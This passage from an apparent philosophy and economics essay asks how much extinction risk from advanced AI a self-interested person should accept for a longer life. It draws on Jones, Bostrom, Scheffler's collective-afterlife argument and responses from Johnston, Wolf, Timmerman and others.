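| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

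In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he called it surprising that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk "from 4 percent to 25 percent or even more."

This is because, as Jones puts it, longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. If $\gamma$ is 2, a year at today's average consumption is worth 6 units of well-being, and a year of infinite consumption is worth only 7. Someone who is already comfortable therefore gains little from more wealth, and even infinite consumption would justify only a 7% risk. A longer life gives her more of the years that extinction would take away. With a death rate of 1% and a discount rate of 1%, her future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/(0.005 + 0.01), or about 67 years. Risking 50 years for a chance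 of 67 makes sense as long as the risk is below 25%, no matter how rich she is.

Jones takes the position of a planner who adds up everybody's well-being, including people born later. But if the birth rate is zero, his formula also describes one selfish person who discounts her own future at 1% a year. Her acceptable risk is much lower than 97% because her life only doubles and she discounts it. Without discounting, doubling her life expectancy would justify a risk of up to 50%, which is also the limit under Bostrom's formula.

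Like Growiec and Prettner, Jones treats the risk of extinction and the individual risk of death alike. But he adds that many people think the two are not equivalent, and that accounting for the difference could lower the acceptable risk.

### Why a selfish person should also pay for safety

In a later paper, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumed that somebody will develop advanced AI anyway and asked how much people should spend on making it safer. He also assumed that people are selfish and place no value on future generations. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so by his basic calculation, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over ten or twenty years, that amount could justify spending 5 to 10% of GDP annually.

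The full model allows for safety spending that works badly. In the main case, the extinction risk is 1% over ten years, research could remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Selfish people should still spend 15.8% of GDP a year. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with widely varying assumptions, including extinction risks from 0% to 2%. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of them, and the average best amount was 8.1%. In 33% of them the best amount was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they measure how robust the result is to his assumptions, not how likely it is to be true.

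It can make sense for a selfish person to accept a 25% chance of extinction for a longer life and also to pay a fortune to reduce that chance by a fraction of a percentage point. Both choices follow from the value of the life she might have. If a successful launch would give her 1,400 years, each percentage point of extinction risk lowers her life expectancy by 14 years. If it would give her only the 40 she already expects, each point lowers it by about five months. A longer potential life makes a risky launch more attractive than no launch, and a safer launch much more attractive than a risky one. Similarly, a patient who would accept a 25% risk of dying in an operation would still pay a lot for a surgeon who could cut it to 20%.

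This differs from Growiec and Prettner's paradox, in which a selfish person who expects extinction becomes less willing to pay for safety. In their model the danger never ends, so someone who survives this year will probably die soon anyway. In Jones's model the danger comes once, and anyone who survives it has a whole life ahead.

However, selfish people should want more spending on AI safety than they would choose to fund themselves. In Jones's model a single decision-maker chooses for everyone, so everyone else matches each dollar she spends. A real person who spent 1% of her income on AI safety would barely change the risk. If she were purely selfish, she should vote for a tax that pays for safety research but keep her money if the tax failed. Jones thinks the amount of safety without government intervention would almost certainly be inefficient, and he raises the idea of taxing AI chips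 to fund research.

### Consent, real preferences and earlier generations

Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. He grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which he finds somewhat excessive, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy makes the omission conspicuous, since a surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient even if the odds are good. In the online discussion of his paper, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it.

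That is a fair defence of doing the calculation. Consent doesn't affect whether the gamble is good for the 40-year-old, only whether other people may take it on her behalf. But the operation has billions of patients, who must all have it on the same day. Her father's best date is today and hers may be fifteen years away, so any date sacrifices someone's interests. The world's median age is a little over 30, so a vote of healthy, purely selfish people would probably favour waiting if they expected safety to keep improving.

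Häggström also doubts that people want what the model assumes they want. He thinks most people would find it mad to be asked what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that the average person wouldn't accept even 1%, let alone 95%. A defender could say that these people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers it unacceptable paternalism to impose a 95% risk of death on that basis.

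People might refuse such an offer for several reasons, only some of which suggest a mistake in the calculation. They may not believe they would get the thousand years, or they may care about humanity's future for its own sake, which the paper's critics and defenders have argued over at length. Neither reason shows that 97% is the wrong answer for a selfish person who does believe the offer. Attitudes to risk are a better objection. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between dying immediately and doubling their remaining life, even with an extra year added, although the gamble would raise their life expectancy.

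He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health, as evidence that old people still value more life. The study also suggests that they have more to lose than the formula implies, because the formula reduces the value of their remaining years for poor quality. People who won't give up more than a month of that year for excellent health may also be unwilling to risk all of it on a launch.

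Others may think that a life of about seventy years is already full. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view, and it implies that the 40-year-old should accept almost no risk just to live longer. He suspects that the view is appealing because old age now brings illness, loneliness and lost abilities. I think he is right. Another healthy decade at 70, with healthy friends of the same age, seems valuable for the same reasons as a healthy decade at 40.

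Another objection is that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Suppose a generation has an average of 30 years left, and a dangerous experiment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. That chance adds about 1.4 years to each person's life expectancy. Since extinction would take 30 years from each of them, they should accept up to a 4.6% chance that the experiment kills everybody. If fifty generations in a row had taken such a gamble, humanity would have had only about a one-in-ten chance of surviving.

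Defenders can reply that alchemists never had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and that today's evidence about AI is much better than any evidence about elixirs. But the argument would justify the gamble to anyone who believed the odds were high enough, even if they were wrong. A 3% discount rate is a better defense, because it cuts the risk that this generation should accept from 4.6% to about 0.1%. The argument recommends the most reckless gambles to people who care about their distant years as much as their near ones.

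Even then, the objection doesn't show that the gamble would have been bad for the generation that took it. The losers would have been their descendants, including everyone alive now, whom a purely self-interested person doesn't count. So the objection is a strong reason not to let one generation's self-interest settle the policy. Bostrom defends his paper as an attempt to work out what one moral view implies, and notes that voters and governments often act on concerns narrower than the interests of everyone alive.

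### What AI company leaders say about their own survival

If AI company leaders reasoned this way about their own lives, it would be in their own interest to take large risks with everyone else's. SIEPR quotes Jones's warning that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. The leaders' public remarks are weak evidence that they are driven by the prospect of a longer life for themselves.

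Elon Musk has come closest to making this argument. At the launch of his company xAI's chatbot Grok 4 in July 2025, he asked whether an intelligence far greater than our own would be bad or good for humanity, and said it would most likely be good. According to Fortune (2025), he added that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility that it would not be, because "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports the same remark. Musk accepts AI risk partly for the sake of his own experience, but he wants to witness a great event, whether it turns out well or badly, rather than to live longer. His reason would also appeal to someone who expected a normal lifespan.

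Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has linked his sense of urgency to the death of his father in 2006, from an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later, according to a separate article in Fortune (2025). This is close to Bostrom's point that people die when a medicine that would have saved them arrives slightly too late. But Amodei was talking about his father's survival rather than his own, and he was answering people who call him a "doomer" who wants to slow things down. Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than commercial incentives do, and does not suggest that he is trying to escape his own death.

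Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that he does not want to live forever. Windows Central's *Forever seems like a long time* reports his view that continued progress requires death, turnover and new people. He could still want to live to 200, so this doesn't rule out a personal interest in longer life, but someone risking extinction to avoid dying would say the opposite.

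## The case that a good life depends on humanity continuing

In the calculations that favour the gamble, extinction is no worse for a person than a fatal heart attack. Scheffler (2012) argued in *The Afterlife* that much of what makes people's lives worth living depends on humanity having a future they won't live to see. If he is right, losing the gamble might deprive a person of more than her remaining years.

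### The doomsday scenario

In these lectures, given at Berkeley, Scheffler asked his audience to imagine knowing that they would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the earth thirty days after they died. He admits that the title is a tease, since he does not believe that anyone survives death. By "the collective afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after we die. He also admits that he leaves out details that might matter, such as whether anyone else knows about the asteroid, and that guesses about how people would react to such a strange situation are unreliable. But he thinks a few reactions are clear enough to build on.

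A person could reason that the collision in Scheffler's scenario won't shorten her life or give her any painful experiences, so it doesn't matter to her, but few people would. Scheffler concludes that people care about things other than their own experiences. Someone might object that dreading the collision is itself an experience. He replies that people dread it only because it already matters to them.

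That is right, but it shows less about self-interest than it seems to. People care about many events that don't affect how well their own lives go, such as the recovery of the stranger in Parfit's example. A hedonist can agree that the 40-year-old would be appalled by the asteroid and still say that it harms her only because her distress makes her life less pleasant.

Few people would respond by adding up consequences either. The end of the world would stop love, friendship and creativity, but also torture and genocide, and it isn't immediately obvious which side weighs more. Yet people would be dismayed before working out the total. Scheffler takes this to show that people want particular things to last, not only the best possible sum of consequences. He thinks that valuing something involves wanting to preserve it, almost by definition. People write wills partly to look after what they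 value once they are dead, and the asteroid would defeat all such efforts at once.

### Projects that would lose their point

Scheffler expects that people who knew about the asteroid would also live differently. Many of their projects would matter less to them, in that they would see weaker reasons to continue, care less about how the projects went, and doubt that the work was worth doing.

His main example is cancer research. A cure may be decades away, so the asteroid makes it unlikely that anyone will ever find one. Even a cure found tomorrow would help people only for a short time, whereas most of its value would have come from the lives it saved over centuries. He thinks a project is vulnerable if its goal is distant or its benefits depend on lasting a long time. That covers much of science and medicine, most attempts to reform institutions, and a good deal of building. In his short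 2013 *New York Times* essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, he adds the examples of an engineer who makes bridges safer in earthquakes and a carpenter who cares about making things that last.

He is less sure about art and scholarship. Novelists, composers and historians usually have some future audience in mind, and the asteroid would leave them an audience for only a few years. Having children would clearly lose much of its appeal, since every child would be dead within a month of the parent's death. People who decided against it would also give up everything that goes with raising a child. He thinks the pursuit of comfort and pleasure would suffer least, though he wonders how much would still be comforting.

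Altshuler (2020), in *The Significance of Future Generations*, grants that most people don't do cancer research, but he thinks ordinary hobbies have some of the same structure. Someone may take up brewing beer for the fun of experimenting, but if she sticks with it, she will probably come to care that other people go on brewing after her. Extinction could then damage something she is committed to, which it could not do when she was only experimenting for fun. Scheffler makes a similar point about traditions, whose purpose is to keep what people value going for longer than one lifetime.

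A sceptic can say that this is ordinary good sense, because there is no reason to pursue a goal that you know you can't reach. Scheffler agrees, but he thinks this misses how surprising it is that the deaths of strangers after her would make the cancer researcher's work pointless when her own death doesn't. She works happily even though she expects to die long before anybody finds a cure.

### People who outlive us

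Most people hope that some of those they love will outlive them, partly because they don't want their friends and children to die young and partly, less nobly, because they would rather not be the one left grieving. Scheffler thinks there is another reason. People who will remember us "personalize" our relation to the future, so a dying woman can imagine the world after her death as a place where she would still belong, if only she could be there. He compares that world to "a party one had to leave early".

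People can also take comfort in the survival of groups they belong to, even if nobody in those groups will remember them. An 85-year-old whose friends have all died may still feel at home in a future where people speak his language, sing the hymns he grew up with and support his football team. Extinction would end all of that, whereas a shipwreck that drowned everyone he knew would not.

Scheffler argues that it is not irrational to take comfort in survivors who will soon be dead themselves. Being remembered makes nobody less dead, but the comfort rests on no false belief or mistake in reasoning, so he finds it hard to see what there is to criticise. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't follow that an unforeseen extinction takes the comfort away. The 40-year-old who dies in her sleep enjoyed it until her last evening. Extinction makes her worse off in this respect only if the comfort was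 worth less to her because it was misplaced, as someone might say of the happiness of a wife whose husband is secretly unfaithful.

### The infertility scenario

People might be horrified by the asteroid only because it would kill their loved ones. To rule this out, Scheffler borrows the premise of P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Humanity will end when the people now living have died, but they and their loved ones can all live full lives. Everyone now alive will die in our own situation too. The only difference is that in the novel no new people will be born.

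In the novel, many people kill themselves and most of the rest sink into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, so the British government opens "national porn shops" in case the infertility proves temporary. With no babies to look after, people lavish attention on dolls and pets. Theo, the Oxford don who narrates part of the story, still tries to enjoy books, music and wine, but they rarely give him pleasure, and when they do, it hardly differs from pain.

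Scheffler grants that a novelist's speculations have no special authority, and he doesn't need every detail to be right. He relies on a weaker claim, the afterlife conjecture, which holds that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them, and become emotionally detached from them. He finds this plausible and stipulates that it is true. The rest of his case therefore depends on a prediction that he supports with thought experiments and a novel, not with evidence of how people behave when they expect humanity to end.

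Jonathan Schell, an American journalist, described much the same case ten years before James. In *The Fate of the Earth*, a book about nuclear war, Schell (1982) imagined the release of a substance that sterilised everybody and did no other harm. Everyone would live as long as before, but humanity would die out. Schell called this extinction a "second death", separate from the deaths of individuals, and expected the last generation to find marriage, politics, art and learning futile.

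He also raised the thought behind the claim that extinction is no worse for a person than ordinary death. If a person's own death takes everything from her, he asked, "can everything be taken away from us twice?" His answer gives only limited support to the view that extinction is worse. Extinction prevents births, and everyone now alive has already been born, so he thought the loss of future births could not be a matter of "immediate, selfish concern" to any of them. But extinction does threaten the world that people share, and he thought this danger harms people while they live, because someone who dies expecting humanity to end lacks the consolation that others will be there to mourn. He conceded that nobody could prove that the nuclear threat had changed how people lived.

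The dismay in the infertility scenario might simply be shock, since the characters grew up expecting humanity to continue. People who had always known they were the last generation might accept it as calmly as we accept our own mortality. Scheffler doubts this and thinks it at least as likely that such people would never have gained any confidence in the value of what they did, but both views are guesses.

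Another explanation is that the youngest would grow old with nobody to feed or nurse them, which would make them less willing to support their own elders in the meantime. Scheffler accepts that this would be part of the trouble. But he finds it incredible that the last people, even if robots kept them comfortable, would be no more distressed by the end of humanity than we are by ordinary death. The fear of a neglected old age is self-interested, but it is a reason to dread a slow extinction and doesn't apply to a woman who dies with everyone else overnight.

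### Whether humanity's survival matters more to us than our own

Everyone now alive will be dead in little more than a century, but we don't regard this as a catastrophe. We would regard the infertile world as one, even though the same people die there at the same ages. Scheffler concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival, and he takes this to show that people are less egoistic than they think.

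He limits his claim with the words "in some respects." He thinks people's ability to find things worthwhile depends more on their confidence that humanity will survive than on any confidence that they themselves will, but he doesn't claim that they generally care more about humanity's survival than their own. People who know that they will die still plan careers and plant trees. He thinks they would find this much harder if they knew that humanity was about to end.

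One might object that nothing would matter to us without oxygen either, yet nobody thinks oxygen matters more than life. Similarly, the lack of some mineral in people's diet might make them lose interest in their work. Scheffler replies that the survival of humanity, unlike the mineral, also matters to people in its own right. They would also see the approaching end of humanity as a *reason* to care less about their work, whereas the missing mineral would only cause them to care less. A researcher who recovered from the deficiency would regard her past apathy as an illness, while one who gave up because of the asteroid would think she had understood her situation correctly.

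Hiller argues that the reasoning behind the comparison is fallacious, and the fact that more depends on one thing than on another certainly doesn't by itself show that it matters more. A surgeon with a terminal illness may go on operating for months, but she would have to stop at once if her hands began to shake. Her work depends more on steady hands than on a long future, but it doesn't follow that she would rather die than have shaky hands.

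Scheffler offers a better test by posing a choice. You can die sooner and have humanity survive long after you, or live longer but spend your remaining years as the only human on earth. He would take the earlier death without hesitation, but this preference has more to do with solitude than with the future, because he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on alone. The philosopher Niko Kolodny suggested a version that avoids this problem, in which you can die sooner and have humanity survive, or live to old age and have humanity perish when you do.

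Kolodny's choice gives a rough upper limit on the extinction penalty $E$. Suppose the 40-year-old would give up at most five of her remaining forty years so that humanity could continue after her. She would presumably make some of that sacrifice for other people's sake, so if she judges her own interests correctly, humanity's survival is worth at most five years to her personally. Someone who would give up nothing should set $E$ at zero.

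People will answer differently, and Scheffler does not claim to speak for everyone. By "we" he means himself and whoever shares his attitudes. He is thinking mainly of people who don't expect to survive their own deaths. People who do may find the end of humanity less threatening, though even they would see little point in looking for a cure for cancer.

In her novel, James also makes an exception for people so egotistic that no catastrophe affects them. If such people exist, the argument applies least to the most selfish people. But Scheffler suggests that even an "egotistic tycoon" devoted to his own glory might find his ambitions pointless if humanity were about to disappear.

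### Believing in a future and having one

All these reactions belong to people who know that the end is coming. The 40-year-old who dies in her sleep never finds out. Scheffler separates claims that are easy to run together, and the difference decides whether his argument applies to her:

- The attitudinal claim is that things matter to people only as long as they are confident that humanity will continue.
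- The evaluative claim is that things are actually valuable only if humanity does continue, whatever anyone believes.
- The justificatory claim is that people have good reason to care about things only if humanity continues.

He intends each claim to cover many, but not all, of the things people value. The afterlife conjecture directly supports only the attitudinal claim. To go beyond that claim, he imagines people who have lost heart because humanity will soon end. An all-powerful being could restore humanity's future, or it could give people a drug that made them falsely believe that humanity had a future. They would not think these options equally good, so they must believe that the future itself matters, and not just their confidence in it.

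Scheffler says that people who lose faith in their work because humanity will not continue could be wrong. He thinks this is implausible for cancer research or keeping a community alive, but he is less certain about a historian who loses faith in his research on Bulgarian military history. The historian may be making a mistake, or he may have discovered that his work was valuable only as part of a continuing human history.

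If only the attitudinal claim is true, extinction is no worse for the sleeping woman than ordinary death, because she was confident to the end that humanity would continue. It would be worse only for people who see it coming. If the evaluative claim is true and she was a cancer researcher, her work was worth less than if she had died alone. Even then, $X$ is lower than $A$ only on a theory of well-being that counts this loss, as Parfit's Success Theory can and hedonism cannot.

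Other arguments that people need the future do not apply to her. Ernest Partridge denied that events after death can alter any moment of a life, but he still thought that everyone needs to care about something beyond their own lifetime. In *Why Care About the Future?*, he called this need "self transcendence" and held that people who feel no concern for their successors impoverish their own lives and deserve pity as well as blame. These views are consistent because caring about the future enriches a person's life while she is living it, and an extinction she never learns of cannot undo that.

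Scheffler returned to the subject in 2018 with *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, which gives several reasons to care about the people who come after us. They include love of humanity, the wish to preserve what we value, and a kind of reciprocity, since future people depend on us and we depend on them. Others, which he calls reasons of interest, arise because the value of many of our activities depends on humanity surviving long after us. According to a review by the Oxford philosopher Greaves, Scheffler is careful to deny that these reasons of interest are purely self-interested.

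Greaves also questions whether the existence of future people makes our lives more valuable. Given that they will exist, we may live better by doing something for them. That would not imply that our lives must be worse if they will never exist, because we might live just as well by doing something else. This objection is weaker in the case of the researcher who dies overnight because, unlike someone who knows that the end is coming, she has no time to change her projects.

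How much a person stands to lose depends on what she spends her life on. Scheffler thinks relief from severe pain would matter just as much in an infertile world, and that friendship would keep much of its importance and might even gain some. But friends usually share interests outside the friendship, and those interests might fade. The end of humanity can't make putting a hotel on a Monopoly board more pointless, because it was already pointless in the relevant sense. On this account, $E$ should be small for a woman who lives for her friends, dinners and card games, and larger for one who gave up most of those things to work on a vaccine.

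It also depends on how long humanity would otherwise have lasted. In the film *Annie Hall*, nine-year-old Alvy refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. The scene is funny because that day is billions of years off, and Scheffler agrees that people need humanity to last for a healthy and indefinitely long time after they die, but not forever. He is not sure there is a good reason for drawing the line there, and suspects that people can't fit billions of years into their thinking about what matters. But if he is right about what people need, a woman who already expects a nuclear war to finish humanity off soon after her death has much less of a future to lose by gambling.

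## The case that a life can go well even if humanity soon ends

Humanity will die out eventually, even if it lasts for billions of years. Anyone who thinks a good life depends on humanity's survival has to explain why an end in the next century would spoil our lives when an end in the remote future does not. Scheffler raised this problem himself with the example of Alvy Singer, the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding, and his critics have given it more weight than he did.

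### Alvy Singer's homework

These claims all look plausible, but they can't all be true:

- The end of humanity in billions of years gives Alvy no reason to stop doing his homework.
- The end of humanity soon after his own death would give him a reason to stop.
- The date of the end makes no difference to whether his homework is worth doing.

Alvy, the boy in *Annie Hall*, thinks that even a distant end makes homework pointless, while Samuel Scheffler thinks it matters how soon the end comes. Susan Wolf, a philosopher who commented on Scheffler's lectures, denies that a near end would be a reason to give up such activities. According to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she expects the news to be disorienting at first but sees no good reason why people shouldn't eventually "snap out of it". She argues that with only eighty years left, Alvy would still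 have time to learn something useful, and people would still have time to "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

Wolf also doubts that artists and scholars would give up, since many of them hope only to contribute something to their own generation. According to *Comments to Death and the Afterlife* (2014), a reader's notes on the book, she thinks that caring for other people would remain meaningful too, and that people in the doomsday scenario could lead meaningful but unhappy lives. Her view still implies a loss for people who know the end is coming, since a meaningful but unhappy life may be worse for the person living it than a meaningful and happy one, and a hedonist would count only the unhappiness.

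Scheffler's suggestion that people can't fit billions of years into their thinking is a weak defence of their calm about the distant end, because it explains that calm without justifying it. If people are calm only because they can't grasp the distant end, someone who could grasp it ought to agree with Alvy.

A better reply is that the date matters because some projects do more good the longer humanity lasts. A vaccine that prevents 10,000 deaths a year saves 10,000 people if humanity ends after one year and a million if it ends after a century. Its inventor can be delighted with the million without minding that the total is finite. This justifies treating a near end differently from a distant one for such projects. It gives much less reason to do so for a novel or a dinner party, where Wolf's position remains strong.

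James Lenman argued in 2002 that, since humanity will die out anyway, it makes no difference from an impersonal standpoint whether this happens sooner or later. Scheffler notes that Lenman still thought each generation has good reasons of its own to want it to happen later. Those reasons would explain why the timing matters to people now alive even if it doesn't matter impersonally, but they need not be selfish reasons for any individual.

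Some people accept Alvy's conclusion, reasoning that everything we make will decay and vanish. Trisel (2004), in *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts*, disputed this years before Scheffler's lectures. Love of All Wisdom's *Eventual human extinction and why it matters* (2024) blames the conclusion on a habit of thinking about life's purpose as if humanity would go on forever. Scheffler avoids that habit because he asks only for a long future, but he needs to say how long is long enough.

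### Value that always depends on the next generation

The philosopher Mark Johnston, reviewing Scheffler's book in Boston Review, argued that requiring even a long future leads to trouble. He began by observing that not just any future would do. If our descendants were going to be crime families fighting across the galaxy, or docile food for aliens, he would find that at least as demoralising as no descendants at all. So if our lives depend on a human future, it must be a future in which people live good lives. But then:

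1. A human life can go well only if some later human lives go well.
2. Humanity will have a last generation.
3. No lives come after those of the last generation, so its members' lives do not go well.
4. The only lives that come after those of the previous generation do not go well, so its members' lives do not go well either.
5. The same reasoning applies to every earlier generation, so no human life has ever gone well.

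Johnston compares the idea that our lives go well only if later people's lives do to a Ponzi scheme, a fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and collapses when new investors stop coming. He once heard a dinner party guest say that nobody can flourish unless their children flourish. The last people will have no children, so by her rule they can't flourish, which means their parents can't either, and so on back through every generation of parents.

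Johnston concludes that the first premise is false. People take joy in eating, conversation, music, sex and the company of their friends, and this joy is a proper response to something good that is already there. Helping someone in distress is worth doing for the same reason. He thinks even the last people could be grateful for the good that human lives had contained, as a person can be grateful when she is dying, although horror would mute their gratitude.

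Scheffler can reply that he never accepted the first premise. He says that *many* of the things we value depend on humanity's future, but makes exceptions for friendship and relief from pain. However, he also says that humanity must have a future for the idea that things matter to keep a secure place in our thinking, which sounds a lot like the first premise. He would do better to drop that sentence and say that humanity's future adds to the value of lives that already have some value of their own.

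A simple formula shows that this more modest view escapes the objection. Let $s$ be the value a life has whatever comes after it, and let $d$, a number between 0 and 1, be the share of the next generation's value that carries back to the people before them. If $V_1$ is the value of a life in the last generation, $V_2$ the value of a life in the generation before, and so on, then

$$V_1 = s, \qquad V_k = s + d\,V_{k-1}.$$

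If $s$ is zero, every $V$ is zero, which is Johnston's Ponzi scheme. But if $s$ is 10 and $d$ is one half, a life in the last generation is worth 10, and lives in the generations before it are worth 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20 without reaching it. A person in the last generation loses half the value her life could have had, while a person ten generations from the end loses about a tenth of a percent. On these assumptions, Alvy should do his homework if the end is billions of years away, but he would lose a good deal if it were eighty years away.

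This reply requires $s$ to be above zero, so the last people's lives still go well to some extent. Scheffler and his critics then disagree only about how much of a life's value depends on what follows it. The numbers above are purely illustrative, and someone who agrees with Johnston about self-standing joy should think that $s$ is large and $d$ is small.

### Stories and their endings

People might also be dismayed at the thought of extinction for a different reason. Johnston points out that we love people in the knowledge that they will die, so we are partly prepared for a death in old age. We don't think of the human species as having a natural lifespan, so its end would shock us in a way that our own deaths do not. If this explains their dismay, it isn't evidence that extinction would make our lives worse.

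Johansson (2015), in *The Importance of a Good Ending*, suggests that Scheffler has underestimated how much people care about things ending well. An asteroid strike would be a terrible end to human history because it would kill billions of people before their time and stop everything halfway, for no reason. If this is what appals us, then our reaction to the doomsday scenario doesn't show that we need people to exist long after our deaths. We may just want human history to end well, whenever it ends.

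Scheffler's natural reply is the infertility scenario, in which nobody dies early but people would still be horrified. That ending is also bad, though, because nobody chooses it and the last people grow old among empty schools. A fairer test would be to imagine that humanity had cured its diseases and finished its great projects, and that its last generation freely decided to have no children and died in comfort thirty years after you. Any dismay people still felt would support Scheffler. Many would probably feel some, but much less than they feel about the asteroid, and the cancer researcher would have no special reason to feel any, since her work would be complete.

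A good ending matters to a self-interested person only if her own life is part of the story that ends. Cholbi (2015), in *Time, Value, and Collective Immortality*, argues that people may differ about this because they have different views of time. Scheffler sees a life as having stages, in which the commitments a person makes at 20 guide what she does at 60. Death cuts this off before she can see how things turn out, and later generations can carry her values further. The philosopher Galen Strawson calls people who experience their lives this way "Narrative". He contrasts them with "Episodic" people, who know that they were once children but have little sense that their present self was there then, or will be there decades later.

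The end of humanity leaves a Narrative person's story without the continuation she hoped for. An Episodic person has no story to finish, but she can still regret extinction for the world's sake rather than her own, because she can think of time as a container for good lives and extinction as making the container smaller. Cholbi calls the Narrative person's hope "strangely egoistic" by comparison, since she needs future people to complete something of hers.

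Cholbi doesn't say which outlook is correct, and he knows of no systematic studies of how common each is. His distinction suggests that the extinction penalty $E$ could be zero for one person and positive for another who leads an outwardly identical life. Scheffler can accept that, because he claims to speak only for people who share his attitudes. But a Narrative outlook alone doesn't make $E$ positive, because someone may see her life as part of a longer human story and still be wrong to think that her life goes worse if the story ends.

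### Replacing the projects that lose their value

Scheffler mostly predicts how people would react to the end of humanity, and he presumes that their reactions would be largely appropriate. In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman asks how they *ought* to react if they want their own lives to go well. He grants that people might despair, but says they could be making a mistake. To keep the question clear, he sets aside social collapse and supposes that when people learn humanity will end, the population is as large as it is now and most of them have many years to live.

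Timmerman separates future-oriented projects, which mainly benefit people who don't exist yet, from present-oriented ones, which benefit people alive now. Medical research is often future-oriented, but most jobs aren't, and the most common jobs at every income level seem to benefit only living people. Scheffler thinks that even present-oriented work would lose some value, because it often belongs to a tradition that the worker hopes will continue. Timmerman answers with the example of Alice, an ice sculptor carving a piece for a single night's exhibition. It will melt by dawn, and nobody may photograph it. If she learns halfway through that humanity has become infertile, the same people will still see the sculpture and enjoy it just as much, so he thinks she would be wrong to value it less.

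He admits that intuitions about Alice differ. A reader who agrees with Altshuler about hobbies could say that a committed sculptor wants other people to keep sculpting, whatever happens to this piece. But that seems to be a separate wish, and leaving it unfulfilled wouldn't make the evening less successful.

Timmerman's main argument is that people could replace the value they lose. Suppose a young cancer researcher reasonably expected her life to be worth 100 units, and news that humanity has become infertile takes 15 units off the value of her research. Her life is worse than she expected only if she can't make up those 15 units by doing something else. He thinks most people could. Distressed people would need therapists, and people whose work had lost its purpose would need help changing careers. More people would want to adopt existing children. Nobody would have to save for descendants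 or conserve resources for the unborn, so people could travel more and live more comfortably. This last gain is smaller than he suggests, since the youngest people would need a liveable planet for another eighty or ninety years.

Timmerman puts most weight on good work that people can already do, above all fighting extreme poverty. If a cancer researcher resigned, an equally capable scientist would probably take her job, so she makes little difference by staying. If she took a well-paid job instead and gave generously to effective charities, he thinks she could save hundreds of children who would otherwise have died. He also cites evidence that this kind of giving benefits the giver.

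The obvious objection is that she could have done this anyway. Timmerman answers with the story of the Griswolds, who spend years studying art for a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They go cycling and see Versailles instead, and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. He argues that the fire was good for them, even though they could have chosen the better holiday all along.

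That is right about the Griswolds, but a person deciding whether to risk extinction can't count a switch to a better project, such as poverty work, as a benefit of extinction, because she can switch today. If she already chooses well among the projects open to her, losing some of them can't help her, and new ones, such as counselling the bereaved parents of a childless world, are unlikely to be better than everything she has lost. Replacing lost projects therefore reduces $E$ for her but doesn't eliminate it. How much of $E$ remains depends on the gap between her best project and the next best, which is probably small for many people.

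Timmerman still thinks people should lament the end of humanity. The world would contain vastly less good than they had expected, and he thinks we should feel something similar if we learned that a black hole had destroyed a distant planet just before intelligent life appeared there. People would also lose things they had built their lives around. A man who had always wanted to be a father might have turned down jobs and saved money for years to prepare for it. He could reasonably grieve even if he later found a life that was just as good. If these reactions are reasonable, the strength of people's horror at extinction is poor evidence of how much worse it would make their lives.

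Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, offers Scheffler's side a way to resist this argument. He thinks the reason to abhor humanity's end is our attachment to humanity, not the contribution we hope to make to its future. A researcher can replace one contribution with another, but if she loves humanity, a new job doesn't replace it. Timmerman could agree, and compare her to a widow who still mourns her husband although the rest of her life goes as well as it would have with him.

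Scheffler could also reply that the replacements might lose their value too. People usually think of a good life as part of a long chain of generations. He suggests that without the chain, reading *The Catcher in the Rye*, trying to understand quantum mechanics or eating an excellent meal might not offer the same rewards. He presents this only as a possibility, and it is hard to believe that the meal would be less rewarding.

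### A teacher, a cancer researcher and a pianist

Suppose that three people aged 40 learn today that no more babies will be born anywhere. Each can expect to live to about 80.

If no more children were born, a 40-year-old primary school teacher would lose the last part of her career, because the youngest children alive would leave primary school in about eleven years. Her pupils would still live full lives, and the reading and arithmetic she taught them would be useful to them for seventy years. Once the schools closed, she could teach adults, many of whom would need to train as nurses and carers for an ageing population. But if she became a teacher for the company of small children, she could not replace that.

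The cancer researcher loses less than Scheffler's example suggests. Her work would still have beneficiaries if nobody dies early, though Timmerman writes that it would have none without future generations. Today's babies will be growing old seventy years from now, and cancer mostly affects older people, so a cure found in 2050 would still spare a great many people. She would lose the centuries of benefit after that, and any basic research that needs a hundred years to produce benefits. She could make up for much of this loss by moving from basic research to testing treatments, which uses most of the same skills.

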